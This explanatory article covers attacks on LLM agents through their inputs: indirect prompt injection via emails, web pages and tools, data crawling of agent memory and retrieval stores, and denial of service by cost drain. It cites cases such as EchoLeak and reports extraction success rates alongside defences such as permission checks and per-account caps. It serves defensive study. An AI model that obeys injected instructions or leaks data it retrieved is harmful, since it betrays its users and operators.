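# Attacks through the input interface of LLM agents: data crawling, denial of service and task hijacking

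## What is an agent's input interface, and who can write to it?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions, carries them out through software tools, reads the results and continues until a task is done. People use agents to write code, search the web, sort their mail and operate a computer's screen. An agent first takes in a request, then the files, web pages, messages and tool results that the task leads to. The channels through which this content reaches the model make up the agent's input interface. The input module is the part of the program that receives the content, checks it and passes it to the model.

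Three kinds of attack enter through the input interface, and all of them exploit the way an agent handles ordinary input. Data crawling uses many automated queries to collect data from or through an agent without permission. Denial of service makes the agent unavailable, slow or too expensive for its legitimate users. Task hijacking makes an agent pursue the attacker's task instead of, or alongside, the user's.

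### The agent loop

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an email assistant to answer a supplier's question about an unpaid invoice. The program first assembles the context, which is the text and images that the model reads at one step. The context starts with the standing instructions of the operator (the company that runs the agent), descriptions of the available tools, and the bookkeeper's request. It does not yet include the supplier's email, so the model outputs a request to search the mailbox for the supplier's name. The program runs the search, appends the email to the context and calls the model again. The model then outputs a request to look up the invoice, and the program appends the record. On the third pass, the model drafts a reply and requests the sending tool. The program sends the message and appends a confirmation. On the fourth pass, the model requests no tool and writes the bookkeeper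 a short note saying the reply was sent, which ends the loop.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, where one request can set off hundreds of tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only outputs a structured request, and the surrounding program or Anthropic's servers run the operation and return the result. A defender can therefore step in before content enters the context or before the program carries out a request.

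Content also stays in the agent's context once it has been added. Codex appends each result to the conversation history and keeps the whole history when the user sends another message. An email the agent opened at the second step is still in the context at the twentieth, unless the program has condensed the conversation to save space.

### Tokens and billing

Before a model processes text, the program converts it into tokens, each usually a word or part of one. Providers bill both input and output by the token. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for Anthropic's most capable generally available model, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

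Tool results count as input. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF about 125,000. At the Fable 5.2 price, reading the page once costs about two cents and reading the paper once costs about a dollar. The account holder pays this no matter who wrote the page or the paper.

An agent usually processes what it reads more than once, because every step sends the accumulated context through the model again. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, the model processes a total of *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens. A hundred average web pages contain 250,000 tokens, but an agent that opens them one after another processes about 12.6 million, which costs $101. Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which reuses the computation for the unchanged beginning of a context. Fable 5.2's price for reused tokens is $0.20 per million, so with caching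 at every step the hundred pages would cost about $5. The beginning must match exactly, and Bolin notes that changing the list of tools halfway through a conversation is enough to lose the saving.

### Who can write to each channel

OpenAI points out that conversations with early AI systems were between one user and one AI, whereas today they may include content from many sources, including the internet. The table sorts the input channels by who can write to them.

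| Channel | What reaches the context | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| User and API requests (an API lets other programs call the agent) | Typed or pasted messages, automated calls | The user; anyone with an account or access key; a stranger whose text the user pastes in |
| Files | Attachments, shared documents, source code | The user; anyone who shares a document or contributes to a code project |
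| Emails and calendar entries | Message text, invitations | Anyone who knows the address |
| Retrieved web pages | Articles, comments, reviews, forum posts | The site's owner; anyone whom the site allows to post |
| Other tool results | Search results, database records, the tools' own descriptions | The tool's provider; whoever supplied the records |
| Screens | Windows, dialogs, notifications | Any site or app that can display something; anyone who can trigger a notification |

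The user controls little of this input. Even in the first row, the user may paste something that a stranger wrote. According to Bolin, Codex gathers its "user instructions" from several sources and adds them under the user's label, so the label does not guarantee that the user typed the words. Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because few users see them, but *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists instructions hidden in a tool's name or description among the known attack routes.

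Strangers can write to an agent's input without owning a website. OpenAI gives the example of a comment on a holiday listing, or a review, that an agent reads while researching a trip. Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers had influenced OpenAI's Atlas browser with a few words in a Google Doc or a clipboard link. Lecture slides from UT Austin add proposed changes to a code project and the outside software packages it depends on. They also include stale files, which can mislead an agent even without an attacker.

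Even a reputable site such as Reddit lets strangers post, so a site's reputation is weak evidence of who wrote a given paragraph on it. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Computer Use agent of the time. The agent handed over private data such as card numbers in ten of ten trials when a Reddit post led it to their fake shop, and in none of ten when they gave it the shop's address directly. These rates are now out of date.

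One customer of a service should have no channel into another customer's conversation, but whether that holds depends on how the operator built the service. *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an operator who has a single account with the model's provider and relies on the model to keep users apart. One customer's information can then leak to another, and an action can be assigned to the wrong person. The paper proposes giving each session its own identifier and storing its history separately, as is standard in web applications. Memory that outlasts a session needs the same care, because text that entered through one channel can return to the context days later with no sign of where it came from.

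### One context, no boundary

In the bookkeeper's example, the operator's rules, the bookkeeper's request and the supplier's email all enter the context as one sequence of tokens. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) attributes the difficulty of separating instructions from data to the architecture, in which every token passes through the same attention mechanism (the operation by which the model relates tokens to one another) with no built-in marker for which is which. Prompt injection means placing instructions in the input so that the model follows them against the intent of its user or operator. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in content that the agent retrieves.

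Telephone networks once had this problem too. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes how they carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle a command. Engineers fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, an approach that became standard in the 1980s.

Databases have an equally clean remedy. A program that looks up a supplier's balance can send the database a command with a gap in it, such as `SELECT balance FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?`. The database works out what the command does without the supplier's name. The program sends the name separately, as a parameter, and the database only compares it with the entries in a column. Even if the name consisted of database commands, none of them would run. In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director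 at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. Because a model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one parameters gave databases.

Developers label the parts of a context. In Codex, each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority), and OpenAI gives every instruction to its models an authority level. Models learn to respect these labels through training, but nothing enforces them the way a database enforces its parameters. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the labels affect a model's internal representation of text. They wrapped identical web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity.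 Because the text was identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the labels. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. With correct labels, the classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without labels and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text. In that last case, the classifier gave the same passages a 2% probability of being user text.

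The style of a passage, much more than its label, determined which role the model's internal state assigned to it. This confusion seems to affect behaviour too. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders lack for the leading commercial models.

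OpenAI's security team writes in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model's training leads it to refuse. But training only makes refusal likely, whereas database parameters guarantee that input is treated as data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise says that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but "do not create a hard security boundary".

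The right boundary is not obvious either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes one popular rule, under which the model follows no instruction in text labelled "data", and leaves open whether full separation is attainable. Applied strictly, that rule would hinder the bookkeeper's assistant. The supplier's email may ask for a copy of the invoice, and a proper answer would include it. The assistant has to act on that request and ignore one for the company's bank password, although both come from the same sender in the same kind of sentence.

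### From a bad input to a bad action

A misleading text may cause a chatbot to give a misleading answer, which its user can still disregard, but an agent may act on the text before anyone looks. The supplier has no access to the bookkeeper's mailbox, but the assistant can read and send mail with the bookkeeper's permissions. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when a party with fewer rights can get it to act on that party's behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and advises developers to assume that an injection could do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

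OpenAI divides the danger into a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that does harm in the wrong circumstances. An attacker usually needs both. An assistant that can read strangers' emails but cannot send or delete anything or make payments has a source but hardly any sink, while the bookkeeper's assistant needs both to do its job. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber security agencies, puts privilege risks first among the agent-specific risks. TechInformed reports the agencies' warning that agents with excessive permissions can amplify a single compromise.

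### What an attacker can damage, and from where

Security engineers classify harm by which of three properties of a system it violates. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can obtain information. Integrity means that no unauthorised party can alter data or what the system does. Availability means that legitimate users can use the system when they need it. For the bookkeeper, a leaked list of clients' bank details is a loss of confidentiality, a false account number in the reply to the supplier is a loss of integrity, and an assistant that has used up its monthly budget by the third of the month is a loss of availability. Kim and colleagues count the draining of tokens as a loss of availability, so an attack can violate availability just by running up the bill, even if the service keeps running.

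Data crawling mainly attacks confidentiality, and denial of service mainly attacks availability. Task hijacking first compromises integrity, but a hijacked agent can go on to leak data or waste money, so Kim and colleagues treat following wrong instructions as a route to all three harms. They also add a goal of their own, contextual security, which requires everything that enters the context to stay in line with the user's task.

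The survey by Kim and colleagues classifies attackers by the access they have during the attack. A user-level attacker can feed content directly into the agent's inputs, as a customer of a public chatbot can. An external attacker cannot interact with the agent and can only change content it may later retrieve, such as a web page, a document or an email. Kim and colleagues consider the external position the most constrained of those they study, yet highly realistic. They also describe an internal attacker, who has access to components such as the model or its memory. This access mostly lies outside the input interface, although Li and colleagues note that an attacker can also corrupt an agent's memory from outside, through repeated interactions.

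Both kinds of outside attacker can run up costs, but they differ in what they get back. A user-level attacker sees each answer and can adjust the next query, which suits data crawling. An external attacker often sees nothing, has to wait for an agent to read the attacker's text, and obtains data only by making the agent send it somewhere.

The same customer can be a user-level attacker when she misuses a shop's chatbot and an external attacker when she writes an email that the shop's internal assistant will open. A user-level attacker can still do harm, because the chatbot acts with the shop's permissions, not the customer's. If it can grant refunds, the chat window gives her both a source, where she can enter a false story about a lost parcel, and a sink, the refund. OpenAI compares this case to a human support worker, whose employer expects some customers to lie and limits how much each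 can be refunded.

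## How are attacks on the input interface classified?

Researchers have classified attacks on agents by the part of the program they target, how they reach it, the harm they do and how long they take. The division into data crawling, denial of service and task hijacking draws on several of these schemes. Data crawling corresponds only roughly to confidentiality, denial of service to availability, and task hijacking to integrity.

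The match is rough because "data crawling" describes a method, "denial of service" a harm, and "task hijacking" a change in what the agent is working on, so one attack can fit two names. Suppose a competitor sends a wholesaler's chatbot 50,000 automated questions to work out other customers' discounts. This is data crawling, but at five cents an answer it also costs the wholesaler $2,500.

The two main forms of denial of service are flooding, which relies on sending many requests, and sponge inputs, which are designed to require far more computation than ordinary inputs. A cap on requests per minute helps against flooding, but a single sponge input can do damage without reaching the cap.

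### Five published schemes

In *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024) divide a system into an input module, a language model, a toolchain (development software, hardware and external tools) and an output module. The division is meant to help engineers quickly find which parts need attention when they face a particular risk. The input module has only two kinds of attack. "Not-suitable-for-work" prompts raise an unsafe subject, such as crime. Adversarial prompts include prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are built to make a model produce content that its provider forbids. Injection is divided into goal hijacking, which replaces the model's task, and prompt leaking, which extracts the operator's hidden instructions. The competitor's questions about discounts fit neither kind well, since each question is harmless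 by itself. The input module also has no category for attacks that exhaust computing resources or budget.

*Large Model Based Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about networks of cooperating agents. It separates security and reliability vulnerabilities, such as manipulated inputs and malicious agents that disrupt other agents, from privacy breaches, such as the misuse of collected data.

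Kim and colleagues distinguish the route of an attack from its result. An external attacker can use three of their six routes: indirect prompt injection, poisoned tools, and malicious data that contain no instructions, such as a false account number on an invoice. The other three are direct injection by a user, and poisoning of the model or of its memory by an insider. Their seven risks form a chain. Untrusted interfaces let in the attacker's content. The model then follows the wrong instructions, lets data flow where they should not go, or makes a mistake of its own. The result is leaked private data, an unauthorised action or corrupted data, or drained resources. These results correspond to losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively.

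This scheme does not clearly cover crawling. Kim and colleagues trace leaks of private data to indirect injection, malicious data and memory poisoning, but do not list direct injection as a cause, so there is no obvious category for a customer who simply questions a chatbot until it reveals private data.

The last two schemes are lists of ten risks each. OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on application security, issued its current list for LLM applications in August. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, introduced a separate list for agents in December 2025. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's guide, the LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model has tools, memory and effects further downstream. Many incidents are borderline,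 and OWASP advises developers to read both lists.

| No. | LLM applications (2026) | Agentic applications (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
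| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

According to Respan, excessive agency means that an application gives the model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. Hidden context exposure covers the extraction of anything the application puts in the context without showing it to the user, including tool descriptions. Unbounded consumption covers denial of service and runaway costs, but also the theft of a model by cloning. Copying a model through many automated queries is a form of crawling, but the LLM list puts it in the same category as denial of service.

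OWASP category numbers are ambiguous without a year because their order can change between editions. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition kept all ten categories of the previous one but reordered eight of them. For example, "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 but means unbounded consumption in 2026.

The next table shows where each scheme would put the three classes of attack.

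| Scheme | Sorts by | Data crawling | Denial of service | Task hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Module | Partly, as prompt leaking | Not in the input module | Goal hijacking |
| Wang and colleagues | Security or privacy | Privacy breaches | Security and reliability | Security and reliability |
| Kim and colleagues | Route and risk | Private data leakage | Resource drain and denial of service | Wrong instruction following; unauthorised action |
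| Sotiropoulos and colleagues (agentic list) | Type of risk | No entry of its own | No entry of its own | Agent goal hijack; tool misuse |
| OWASP (LLM list) | Type of risk | Sensitive information disclosure; hidden context exposure | Unbounded consumption | Prompt injection; excessive agency |

### Two meanings of "interface-level"

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) uses the term "interface-level attacks" only for attacks on agents that operate a graphical screen. Such an agent reads screenshots or an accessibility tree (a text description of the elements on a page, which browsers also supply to screen readers) and responds with clicks and keystrokes. A false dialog box is one example of an interface-level attack. The input interface includes more than screens, so it is also open to attacks that the survey's term excludes, such as a sentence hidden in an email.

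The narrower term is useful in practice because a filter that checks text cannot detect an instruction carried by altered pixels. But the category overlaps with prompt injection in the survey by Shahriar and colleagues, which lists two attacks on web agents under both headings, one through altered pixels and one through the accessibility tree.

Shahriar and colleagues' analysis of entry points comes closer to the wider meaning. They used eight labels to classify 74 papers by the channels through which the attacks reached the agent. The conversation, meaning the user's query and the system prompt, accounted for 56.8% of the attacks. Tool responses were the entry point in 24 papers, observations of the agent's surroundings (such as screens and page contents) in 20, retrieved documents in 17, and messages between agents in only five. They suggest that the conversation leads because it is the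 easiest channel to study, requiring no tools, memory or second agent. The counts are therefore a better guide to what researchers have tested than to how attackers get in.

### Attacks that cross modules

In *Navigating the Risks*, Gan, Yang and colleagues (2024) object that sorting threats by module misplaces those that involve more than one. A leak of private data may originate in the memory of the language model module but become visible only at the output. Goal hijacking can start with the user's request or with data the agent retrieves later. They raise the same objection to a survey that sorts threats by the stage of the agent's operation.

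Cui and colleagues offer a partial answer by letting one risk belong to several modules. They attribute the privacy leak in their example to the input module, the language model and the toolchain, and give a remedy for each: defences against adversarial prompts, training that protects privacy, and repairs to the tools. They do not list the output module, where Gan and colleagues say such leaks occur. Because two surveys can assign the same kind of leak to different modules, the module alone does not reliably describe the attack.

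Gan and colleagues classify threats by source and type instead of by module. The source can be the inputs, the model or a combination of the two, and the type can be security, privacy or ethics. A hijack through a user's message and one through a database therefore have the same source, because both reach the model as input.

The grid is too coarse for someone defending the input interface. Nearly every attack there has the same source, and the grid treats a stranger's email and a customer's request alike. Denial of service also fits badly, because the security type covers incorrect or unwanted outputs, while a sponge input can lead to a good answer that takes many times the usual computation. None of the ten threats that Gan and colleagues review is a denial-of-service attack.

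Still, describing an attack by several separate facts works better than giving it one label. For the input interface, the useful facts are the route (the channel the content arrived through and who could write to it), the aim (what the attacker wanted) and the harm (what the victim lost). The harm can involve more than one of the three security properties and need not match the aim. For example, the competitor described earlier wanted the discounts and had no interest in the wholesaler's bill.

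### One email, several labels

An email that makes an agent leak a file is a good test case for classification, and EchoLeak is a documented attack of this kind. Kim and colleagues describe how a malicious document in a company email enters through the agent's retrieval system and sensitive data end up on the attacker's server, without any action by the user.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify EchoLeak as agent goal hijack, but on the LLM list it would fit both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. The EchoLeak email would also belong in two cells of Gan and colleagues' grid, because they attribute goal hijacking to the inputs but privacy leakage to the inputs and the model combined.

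Separate entries for route, aim and harm remove the need to choose. The route is an email, which anyone who knows the address can send. The aim is to send a file to the attacker's server. The harm is a loss of confidentiality, and also of integrity, because the agent did something its user never requested. Each entry suggests a different precaution. The operator can treat incoming mail as untrusted, restrict where the agent may send data, and limit which files it can open.

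These three entries don't explain why the agent failed, and the sources differ on the reason. Sotiropoulos and colleagues attribute EchoLeak to hidden prompts, which suggests that the model followed the wrong instructions. Kim and colleagues list a risk called hidden prompts, but they attribute EchoLeak to unconstrained data flow, meaning that untrusted content could influence what the agent sent out. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different fixes. The first suggests training the model to ignore hidden instructions, and the second suggests adding a rule to the surrounding program that blocks private data from going to unknown servers.

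### Where to put an attack that fits two classes

Attacks are classified first by the attacker's aim. An attack meant to exhaust the agent's computing resources or budget is denial of service, even if a hidden instruction triggers it. An attack meant to collect data by sending the agent many automated queries is data crawling. Any other attack that makes the agent do the attacker's work is task hijacking.

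Under this rule, EchoLeak is task hijacking with a loss of confidentiality, because the attacker sends an email and does not query the agent. The competitor's 50,000 questions are data crawling, and the bill for answering them is a second harm. An email that keeps an assistant working until its monthly budget runs out is denial of service. Shahriar and colleagues would classify that last case differently, since they discuss resource exhaustion under "agent manipulation", the same heading as goal hijacking.

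The invoice with a false account number is the hardest to classify. It contains no instruction, and the agent is still doing the bookkeeper's task of paying a supplier. It counts as task hijacking because the agent makes the payment the attacker wanted, but a defence that only looks for hidden instructions would miss it.

### Attacks that take effect later

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds a classification based on the time between the arrival of the malicious content and the harm. In an instantaneous attack, both occur within one call to the model. A session-persistent attack takes effect later in the same session, and a cross-session attack takes effect in a future one. A fourth class covers harm that is not limited by session boundaries, such as harm from a hidden trigger in the model's weights or a gradual drift in behaviour.

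Chu counts classical prompt injection as instantaneous. But an agent that reads an email at one step and sends a file two steps later has called the model several times, so by Chu's definition the attack is session-persistent. If the agent saves a note from the email in its long-term memory and leaks the file the following week, the attack is cross-session. Cross-session attacks are much harder to detect because saving the note and reading it a week later both look normal. Neither session contains evidence of both events, so a defender has to audit the memory across sessions.

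Chu combines the time classes with seven layers: the model itself, its reasoning, its memory, its tools, its coordination with other agents, the outside software it depends on, and governance. The layers separate input channels less well than the time classes separate attacks, because the tool layer includes both indirect injection through tool results and direct injection by a user. The layers are more useful for choosing a defence. Chu argues that a control that reads only one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This follows almost directly from how Chu defines the layers, but it matters in practice because, for example, a filter on incoming email does not inspect a note already in memory.

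Sorting attacks only by type can group incidents that call for different defenses. In one incident, a connected mail tool sent hidden copies of messages to an outsider. In another, a file in a software project led GitHub's coding assistant to run an attacker's code. Both carried OWASP's label "LLM07", for insecure plugin design. Chu assigns them to different layers because checking where a tool came from addresses the first, while isolating what tools return addresses the second. The label, from OWASP's 2023 list, is also out of date, since "LLM07" now stands for misinformation.

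For each attack, Chu also records the attacker's position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The goal is to compromise one of the three security properties, most often integrity at every layer. Availability appears only at the tool layer because, according to Chu, agents are seldom the main targets of denial of service. That judgement looks too confident, since Kim and colleagues hold that outsiders and users can drain an agent's resources through every route open to them. Four months after Chu's survey, OWASP also raised unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth place in its ranking.

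Chu's grid also shows which attacks researchers have neglected. Chu assigned 116 papers to its 28 cells, with 144 entries because some papers belong in several. Only nine entries fell in the six cells that combine the top three layers with the two slowest time classes. One person did all the sorting, and Chu does not claim that any count is accurate to better than one paper. But even if each of those six cells were one paper short, they would hold only 15 entries. Chu also found no agent benchmarks that cover cross-session attacks or slower ones.

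## How can an outsider collect private data by questioning an agent?

An outsider can collect private data from an agent by asking many ordinary-looking questions and saving the answers. This user-level attacker sees the agent's final answers but not its instructions, tool requests or search results. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, distinguish this crawling from normal use by its purpose. For example, a patient with a cough wants advice about it, while an attacker wants the whole collection of medical cases behind the advice, perhaps to build a competing service.

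Apart from what the model memorised in training, an agent can only reveal data that the surrounding program has put in its context. Leaks therefore usually happen because the program fetched data for someone who should not see it. This fault takes a different form for each of the four main targets: the memory of other users' sessions, the documents the agent searches, connected business records, and the operator's hidden instructions.

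### Memory of other users' sessions

Some agents save each request and how they handled it. When a new request arrives, the program adds the most similar saved cases to the context as examples. In a hospital, an agent may answer a doctor's question about lab results better if it has already handled a colleague's. Sharing a single memory among all users is a design fault, because the colleague's question may name a patient, and the program can put it in the context of anyone who asks something similar.

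In 2025, an attack called MEXTRA extracted stored requests of this kind through questions alone. Zang and colleagues later used it as a baseline. In *ADAM*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) improved on MEXTRA with adaptive querying, in which earlier answers influence the next question. Their attack estimates what kinds of data the memory contains and chooses questions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They report success rates of up to 100%. This is the share of attempts that succeeded, so 100% does not mean that the attack extracted the whole memory.

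Wizwand's *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)*, a page of benchmark results, compares the two attacks on an agent that answers questions about health records. With GPT-4 as the agent's model, ADAM scored 80 and MEXTRA 55. A companion page, *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on ReAct (test)*, lists scores of 81 and 39 for a general-purpose agent. ADAM led with all four models on both agents. The models are several generations old, so the scores are better evidence of how the attacks rank than of how much data a current agent would leak.

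A crawler can also learn private information without extracting any text. *MRMMIA* (2026) describes an attack that only tests whether a given record is in a chat agent's memory. This leaks less than extracting the record, but confirming that a clinic's agent has someone's medical note in memory may reveal that the person was a patient there.

As with conversation histories, the remedy is to store each customer's memory separately. The program uses the login to select the customer's memory before it searches, so a question cannot match another customer's records, however it is worded. If colleagues benefit from shared examples, the operator can give them a common store without personal details.

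Separating customers' memories does not protect them from a malicious outside tool, so operators still have to vet the tools. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack by such a tool. A user's own memory is in the context when the model writes a request to the tool, so the request can carry private data out. The attack recovered up to 80.0% of the records with no limit on how often users triggered it, and 47.0% with only 20 triggers. Connected agents raise a similar problem, because one agent can pass on what another remembers. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Topology Matters*, recommend sparse connections, as much separation as possible between the attacker's entry point and the target, and access controls on agents that act as hubs.

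Operators can also store less data. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that keeping summaries substantially reduced extraction while only slightly reducing personalisation. Deleting the original record may not be enough, according to the same paper, because copies can survive in summaries, caches and the numerical representations that the program uses for searching.

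### Documents the agent searches

An agent that answers from a company handbook or a clinic's guidelines usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The program searches a document store for the few passages closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's context. The store may contain documents that some users have no right to read. Or the operator may let customers read any passage but do nothing to stop them from copying the whole store. Copying is harder to prevent because each answer is legitimate by itself.

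Zang and colleagues measured how much of a collection an attacker can copy in this way. They gave each agent ten tools, one of which searched the target collection of 200 records. The attacker could not search the collection directly, because the agent's model first chose a tool and condensed the question into search terms. The attack sent 200 questions, using earlier answers to adapt later ones. It recovered an average of 74.3% of the records across six collections, compared with 47.0% for the best earlier method. A record counted as recovered only if the attacker's copy preserved its core information.

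The table gives the results for one collection of each type. In the last column, the attacker again knew what the agent's other tools did, but the operator had instructed the agent to reject extraction attempts.

| Target collection | Attacker knows the other tools' descriptions | Attacker does not know them | Agent has instructions to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical consultations (document store) | 82% | 74% | 58% |
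| Marketing emails (database) | 59% | 54% | 42% |
| Legal texts (search engine) | 74% | 69% | 63% |

These collections were small, and the attacker could ask one question per record. When Zang and colleagues enlarged them but still asked only 200 questions, coverage stayed steady up to 500 records, then fell gradually as the collections grew to 1,000, because each answer can hold only a limited amount of data. A large collection therefore takes longer to copy, but its size doesn't otherwise protect it.

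Filters that examine one question at a time performed poorly. Blocking words associated with copying only reduced the attack's coverage of the medical collection from 82% to 77%, and of the emails from 59% to 58%. A model that judged the intent of each question did better but could not stop the attack, because the intent only shows over a series of questions. The refusal instructions were the most effective of the general defences, but the attacker still obtained more than half of the medical records. Zang and colleagues also set up private agents with similar instructions on three commercial platforms, GPTs, Coze and Dify, and none of the platforms prevented the extraction.

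*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks under four defences and reached a similar conclusion about filters. A model that screened incoming questions blocked most queries from the five attacks that openly ask the system to reproduce its documents. It was ineffective against the sixth, IKEA, which Wang, Qu and colleagues designed to avoid the suspicious wording that detectors look for. But IKEA produces less exact copies, because the system paraphrases the documents when it answers IKEA's natural-sounding questions.

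The strongest protection in the comparison by Qi and colleagues was a minimum similarity score, below which the program discards a passage as too weak a match for the question. Many attacks send unnatural queries that match nothing well. With the minimum in place, the number of distinct passages per 100 retrieved fell from 60.9 to 24.0 for the attack that had done best without it. For IKEA, whose questions resemble real ones, it rose from 24.5 to 31.3. The threshold also reduces how many passages the program retrieves, so IKEA did not necessarily obtain more in total, but the defence was clearly less effective against it. A stricter threshold stopped nearly all the attacks but also discarded many passages that honest users needed.

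The storage format also affects how much an agent leaks. Qi and colleagues found that a store condensed into short statements of fact leaked more private information per token than a store of full texts. Shortening records therefore protects them only if it removes the sensitive details.

### Connected business records

An agent connected to a sales database can look up live records. The usual fault is that the agent has wider access than the person asking. The wholesaler's chatbot, for example, needs only one customer's discounts at a time, but it may sign in to the database with an account that can read everyone's. The model's judgement is then the only safeguard against a competitor obtaining other customers' discounts.

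This fault appears to be common. Zang and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 4,626 tools that supply agents with information, and 56.2% described no access limits by user, document, row or the like. Because a tool may have controls that its documentation omits, they also examined the code of 735 official Dify plugins and found no such checks in 76.2%. AI models did the checking in both reviews, and a company's own database may impose limits that do not appear in a plugin's code. The percentages are best read as a sign that operators cannot assume a tool will restrict access for them.

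The remedy is to check the asker's own permissions at each retrieval, outside the model. In a database, this can take a single extra condition:

`SELECT discount FROM prices WHERE product = ? AND customer = ?`

The model may choose which product to look up, but the program takes the customer's identity from the login. A competitor who lies to the chatbot about who she is will still get only her own discount. Documents can be protected in the same way if the program filters them before the search, so that restricted passages never reach the context. An assistant for employees should retrieve only what both the agent and the person asking are allowed to read. An intern who asks about salaries should get no more from the assistant than from the payroll system. Checking permissions at every retrieval, and not only at login, also covers people whose rights change during a long session.

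Zang and colleagues tested this defence by randomly dividing their collections into three membership levels, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the records. The tool's server checked the account's level before returning anything. The attack recovered nothing from levels above the attacker's own in any of the nine combinations of collection and level. It recovered an average of 68.6% of the records within the permitted levels. Permission checks keep customers out of each other's data, but they do not stop customers from copying the data they are allowed to read.

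### Hidden instructions

Every conversation's context includes the operator's standing instructions and the tool descriptions, which exposes them to prompt leaking by any user. Permission checks cannot prevent this, because the program has to give the model these texts for every user. It is therefore a design mistake to include secrets in them, such as a password or the lowest price that a sales chatbot may accept. The operator can instead keep both in the program that carries out the tool requests and have it reject any offer below the lowest price, so the model never needs to know either secret.

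Tool descriptions can help a crawler somewhat even if they contain no secrets. In the experiments by Zang and colleagues, knowing the descriptions of the agent's other tools raised average coverage from 66.3% to 74.3%. The attack worked well enough without them that keeping them secret gives an operator little protection.

### Limiting how many records each customer sees

If customers may read any record but not copy them all, the operator can limit how many different records each customer receives. Suppose the wholesaler has 40,000 product records and a crawler asks the wholesaler's agent 200 questions a day. If each answer discloses 20 new records, the crawler collects 4,000 a day and has them all in 10 days. A daily cap of 50 different records per account extends this to 800 days, but a crawler with 20 accounts can collect 1,000 a day and finish in 40 days. In general, copying *N* records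 through *a* accounts takes *N*/(*a* × *d*) days, where *d* is the number of new records each account can obtain per day.

Without a cap, ten days is the crawler's best case because it assumes that no records repeat. If each answer contained 20 records chosen at random, the crawler would have seen only about 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of the records after ten days and would need about 46 days to reach 99%. Adaptive querying is dangerous because it reduces this repetition. A limit on requests per minute would not help much, since 200 questions a day is only about one every seven minutes.

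The cap also restricts honest customers, who would exceed it after three answers with 20 different records each. Even ordinary questions can reveal a lot of data over time. When Zang and colleagues put 1,000 expert-level medical questions to an agent with a 200-record collection, the answers revealed the core information of 53% of the records, though little of the original wording. An operator would do better to base the cap on how customers actually use the service, include fewer records in each answer and grant exceptions to customers who need more.

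Counting the records that enter the context is safer than counting text copied into the answers, because the second method would miss paraphrases. Paraphrasing is one reason why the output filter that Zang and colleagues tested could not eliminate leakage. An attacker can get around a cap on each login by opening more accounts, so the operator can apply the cap to each company or payment method instead. The operator can also look for groups of accounts that together work through the whole collection. Zang and colleagues found that ordinary questions kept returning to limited parts of a collection, while their attack spread across it. They call for defences that track the total disclosed over a series of questions.

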